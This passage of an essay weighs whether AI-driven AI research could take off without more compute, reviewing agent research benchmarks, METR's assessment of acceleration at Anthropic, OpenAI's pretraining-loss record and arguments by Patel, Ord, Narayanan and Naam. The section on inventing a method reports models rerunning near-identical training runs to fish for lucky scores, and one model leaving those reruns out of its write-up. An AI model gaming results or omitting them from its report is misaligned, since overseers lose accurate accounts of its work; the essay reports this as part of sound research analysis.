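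None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component missing from the published literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. The experts' submissions didn't either. About 72% of them combined existing parts, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a part. The tasks may just have rewarded good combinations, in which case the results can't show whether either side can invent.

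The tasks were also easier to check than most research because each came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant and the experts were not tested on the harder version. Feeding the three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, raises its probability of a takeoff set off by better research judgement alone from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend measured on one chip also holds for research on thousands.

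Models did less well when they had to rank experiments in advance. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments, rank them and predict which would succeed. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals as sound, valuable and new. But the experiments the models ranked first were not measurably better than the ones they had written down first. A company would need a good ranking if it had too few chips to run all 415. The models in Jaffe and Sherburn's test could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, which may explain why they did better.

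### Inventing a method

Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for further training an already trained language model. They gave each model a strong existing method to improve on, 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. The human result for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either model to have seen it in training.

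On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. After Owen and Bye allowed for that, the figure fell to 15%, and even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 reached 2%, effectively no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described these repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left them out of its write-up. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a related weakness in Fable 5.1. The best human experts measured the random variation between runs before trusting an improvement, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check.

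More chips would probably not have made these attempts succeed. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and were probably trained on the SDPO paper, still scored below the original. So did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Even with 3,000 chip-hours, the models evidently had trouble implementing a known idea as well as coming up with one.

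Kirgis and colleagues found a similar limit in more open-ended work. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. They proposed research directions close to those in the original human-written papers, but tested and rejected them using small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When an automated reviewer criticized their work, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

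Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of their $3,000 allowance for model use unspent, so compute did not hold them back. They failed for lack of judgement. More copies of the same agent would have had the same limits, like the apple-picking robots in Cunningham and Shetty's example, which can all reach only the same branches.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Newer models have also come out since. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on Jaffe and Sherburn's test, and Opus 5.5 scored 2.30. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the two questions, but both models predate the best ones on sale at the end of 2026. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November, AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some company projects, but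 people still set the priorities and judge the results.

### Speed-ups inside AI companies

AI companies have far more compute than these tests allowed and can combine agents with expert staff, so their overall pace is a better guide to how much AI research assistance helps in practice. That pace is harder to interpret, though, because the companies' staff and chips grow at the same time. METR (2026) pointed out in July that measuring AI's share of progress requires first estimating how much came from human research and how much from training compute.

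METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, assessing how much its AI R&D had accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the figures behind this estimate: scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

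METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time of its visit. If so, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic had credited the jump in ability of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to human research rather than AI.

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have contributed to progress in both periods by growing at its old rate, with the doubling coming on top of that. The finding also covers only the compute used to train models, not the compute used for experiments along the way. Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed, so the result can't show that its researchers would have sped up without more chips.

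Even with a fixed stock of chips, a doubling in the speed of progress would not show how easily research labour can replace compute. With equal weights in the economists' formula, doubling the speed takes 4 times the research labour if there is no cap on the speed-up from extra labour, and 5.2 times if that speed-up is capped at just under 6 times. Nobody can measure Anthropic's effective research labour precisely enough to distinguish these cases. Its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies a speed-up of more than twofold for individual researchers from coding agents alone, but code is only one part of research.

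Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether compute had begun to limit progress. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding based on evidence that outsiders did not see. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of this.

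The companies are also using more and more compute for AI research assistance. Patel reports from OpenAI's figures that the heaviest-using tenth of its researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agent use a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. With a fixed stock of chips, that growth would probably have left less compute for experiments.

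#### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The most striking sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives OpenAI's record of how well its models predict a fixed sample of the company's code that is kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76.

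*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. At the new rate, the score would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. Thinking before answering does not lower this score, so it reflects what the models learned in training and not gains from play-time compute.

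OpenAI's record plots scores against release dates rather than compute, so it cannot show whether a model improved because of better methods, better data or longer training. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, so more training compute is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless the increase was enormous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If that is right, OpenAI's final training runs need not have grown much. But its experiment compute may have grown a great deal in the same year, and the record does not show whether people or agents found the improvements.

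#### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the same pattern at his own company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan said that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

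Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two remarks are consistent if compute matters mostly for finding algorithms and less for the final runs. Pluribus showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Kaplan's account fits the poker argument's first premise, that new methods cut the compute a system needs, but it counts against the idea that finding those methods took little compute.

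The company figures show AI helping to speed up AI research while the supply of chips was also growing. They count against the prediction that agents would add little, and against the idea that progress comes only from larger final training runs. A software-only takeoff assumes that experiment compute stays constant, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported progress over a period when that was true.

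### The argument from mathematics

AI can make progress in mathematics without running training experiments. Checking a proof means reading it or running a short program, so nearly all the compute goes to thinking. Mathematics therefore shows how far thinking can go when experiments do not limit it.

In 2023 the best language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By autumn 2026 OpenAI had reported hundreds of results on problems that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades, and one of its systems had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Patel expects similarly fast progress in AI research, with AI matching the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months.

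His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI advanced fastest in mathematics on well-defined problems with checkable answers, through persistence and by connecting ideas from distant fields.
2. Most progress in deep learning has come from the same kind of work. It has needed little new theory.
3. AI companies care whether a method makes training more efficient or models smarter, and a test can answer that.
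4. So the skill that AI has shown in mathematics is worth even more in AI research than in mathematics.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects to reading too much into the mathematical results. He sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry, rather than just prove what people ask it to. Patel accepts much of this but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He argues that mathematicians value a proof mainly for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company would happily work through thousands of disconnected improvements.

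That reply is weaker on compute than on Ord. Patel groups mathematics and AI research together because both have checkable answers, but the checking takes very different amounts of compute. The record NanoGPT run took 1.43 minutes on eight chips, or about 11 chip-minutes. A company with 100,000 H100s could do more than 12 million such runs in a day. At top speed, the same chips would need nearly twelve days for one run of 10²⁶ operations, Kaplan's upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. If an improvement is detectable in the small run, AI research is almost as well suited to automated search as mathematics is. If it is detectable only near the size of the large run, the company can do about thirty tests a year.

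The third step of Patel's argument can also support either side. AI companies don't need a theory of why a method works, but without one they can be sure it works only by trying it. A mathematician who understands a problem can rule out many approaches without any experiment. Better theory would let AI researchers do more of this, so the theory-building that Ord finds missing might be what a company short of chips would need most. However, models have become better at predicting the results of experiments, which suggests that they can learn some of this skill from experience, without a theory that anyone could write down.

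Pachocki also draws the comparison with mathematics, and he thinks a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. His evidence is more relevant than Patel's in that it concerns AI research itself, but the advances he has in mind would come at a company that has been adding chips.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and one of Kirgis's co-authors, doubts the second step. Kirgis and colleagues argue that much of AI research requires choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognizing when to start again, and that agents cannot do this through a series of small improvements to a fixed score. They cite the rejected papers as evidence. They are also cautious about the companies' own reports. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks,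 but Sol's 81-page safety document does not mention this.

Patel could answer that agents need not do all of that. If people choose the questions and agents do the well-defined work, research still speeds up, as METR found at Anthropic. But people would then remain one of the scarce inputs, and AI could not improve itself without them. Narayanan's objection, which does not depend on compute, is therefore stronger against a takeoff that runs without people than against a large, temporary acceleration.

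Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, raised a different doubt in his 2014 essay *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. He thought that creating a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. If the difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, and a mind twice as intelligent does research twice as fast, then each doubling of intelligence would be four times as hard as the last and take twice as long. The loop would therefore slow down even with unlimited chips.

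Naam guessed the exponent long before AI could do any research. The mathematical results count somewhat against a steep exponent, since AI went from school competitions to a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. They don't refute it, because companies greatly increased the compute and the number of people behind those systems over the same period. OpenAI's falling loss is ambiguous for the same reason. Naam's question is how quickly research gets harder as software improves, and a record of improvement can answer it only if someone has also counted the people, agents and chips that went into each step.
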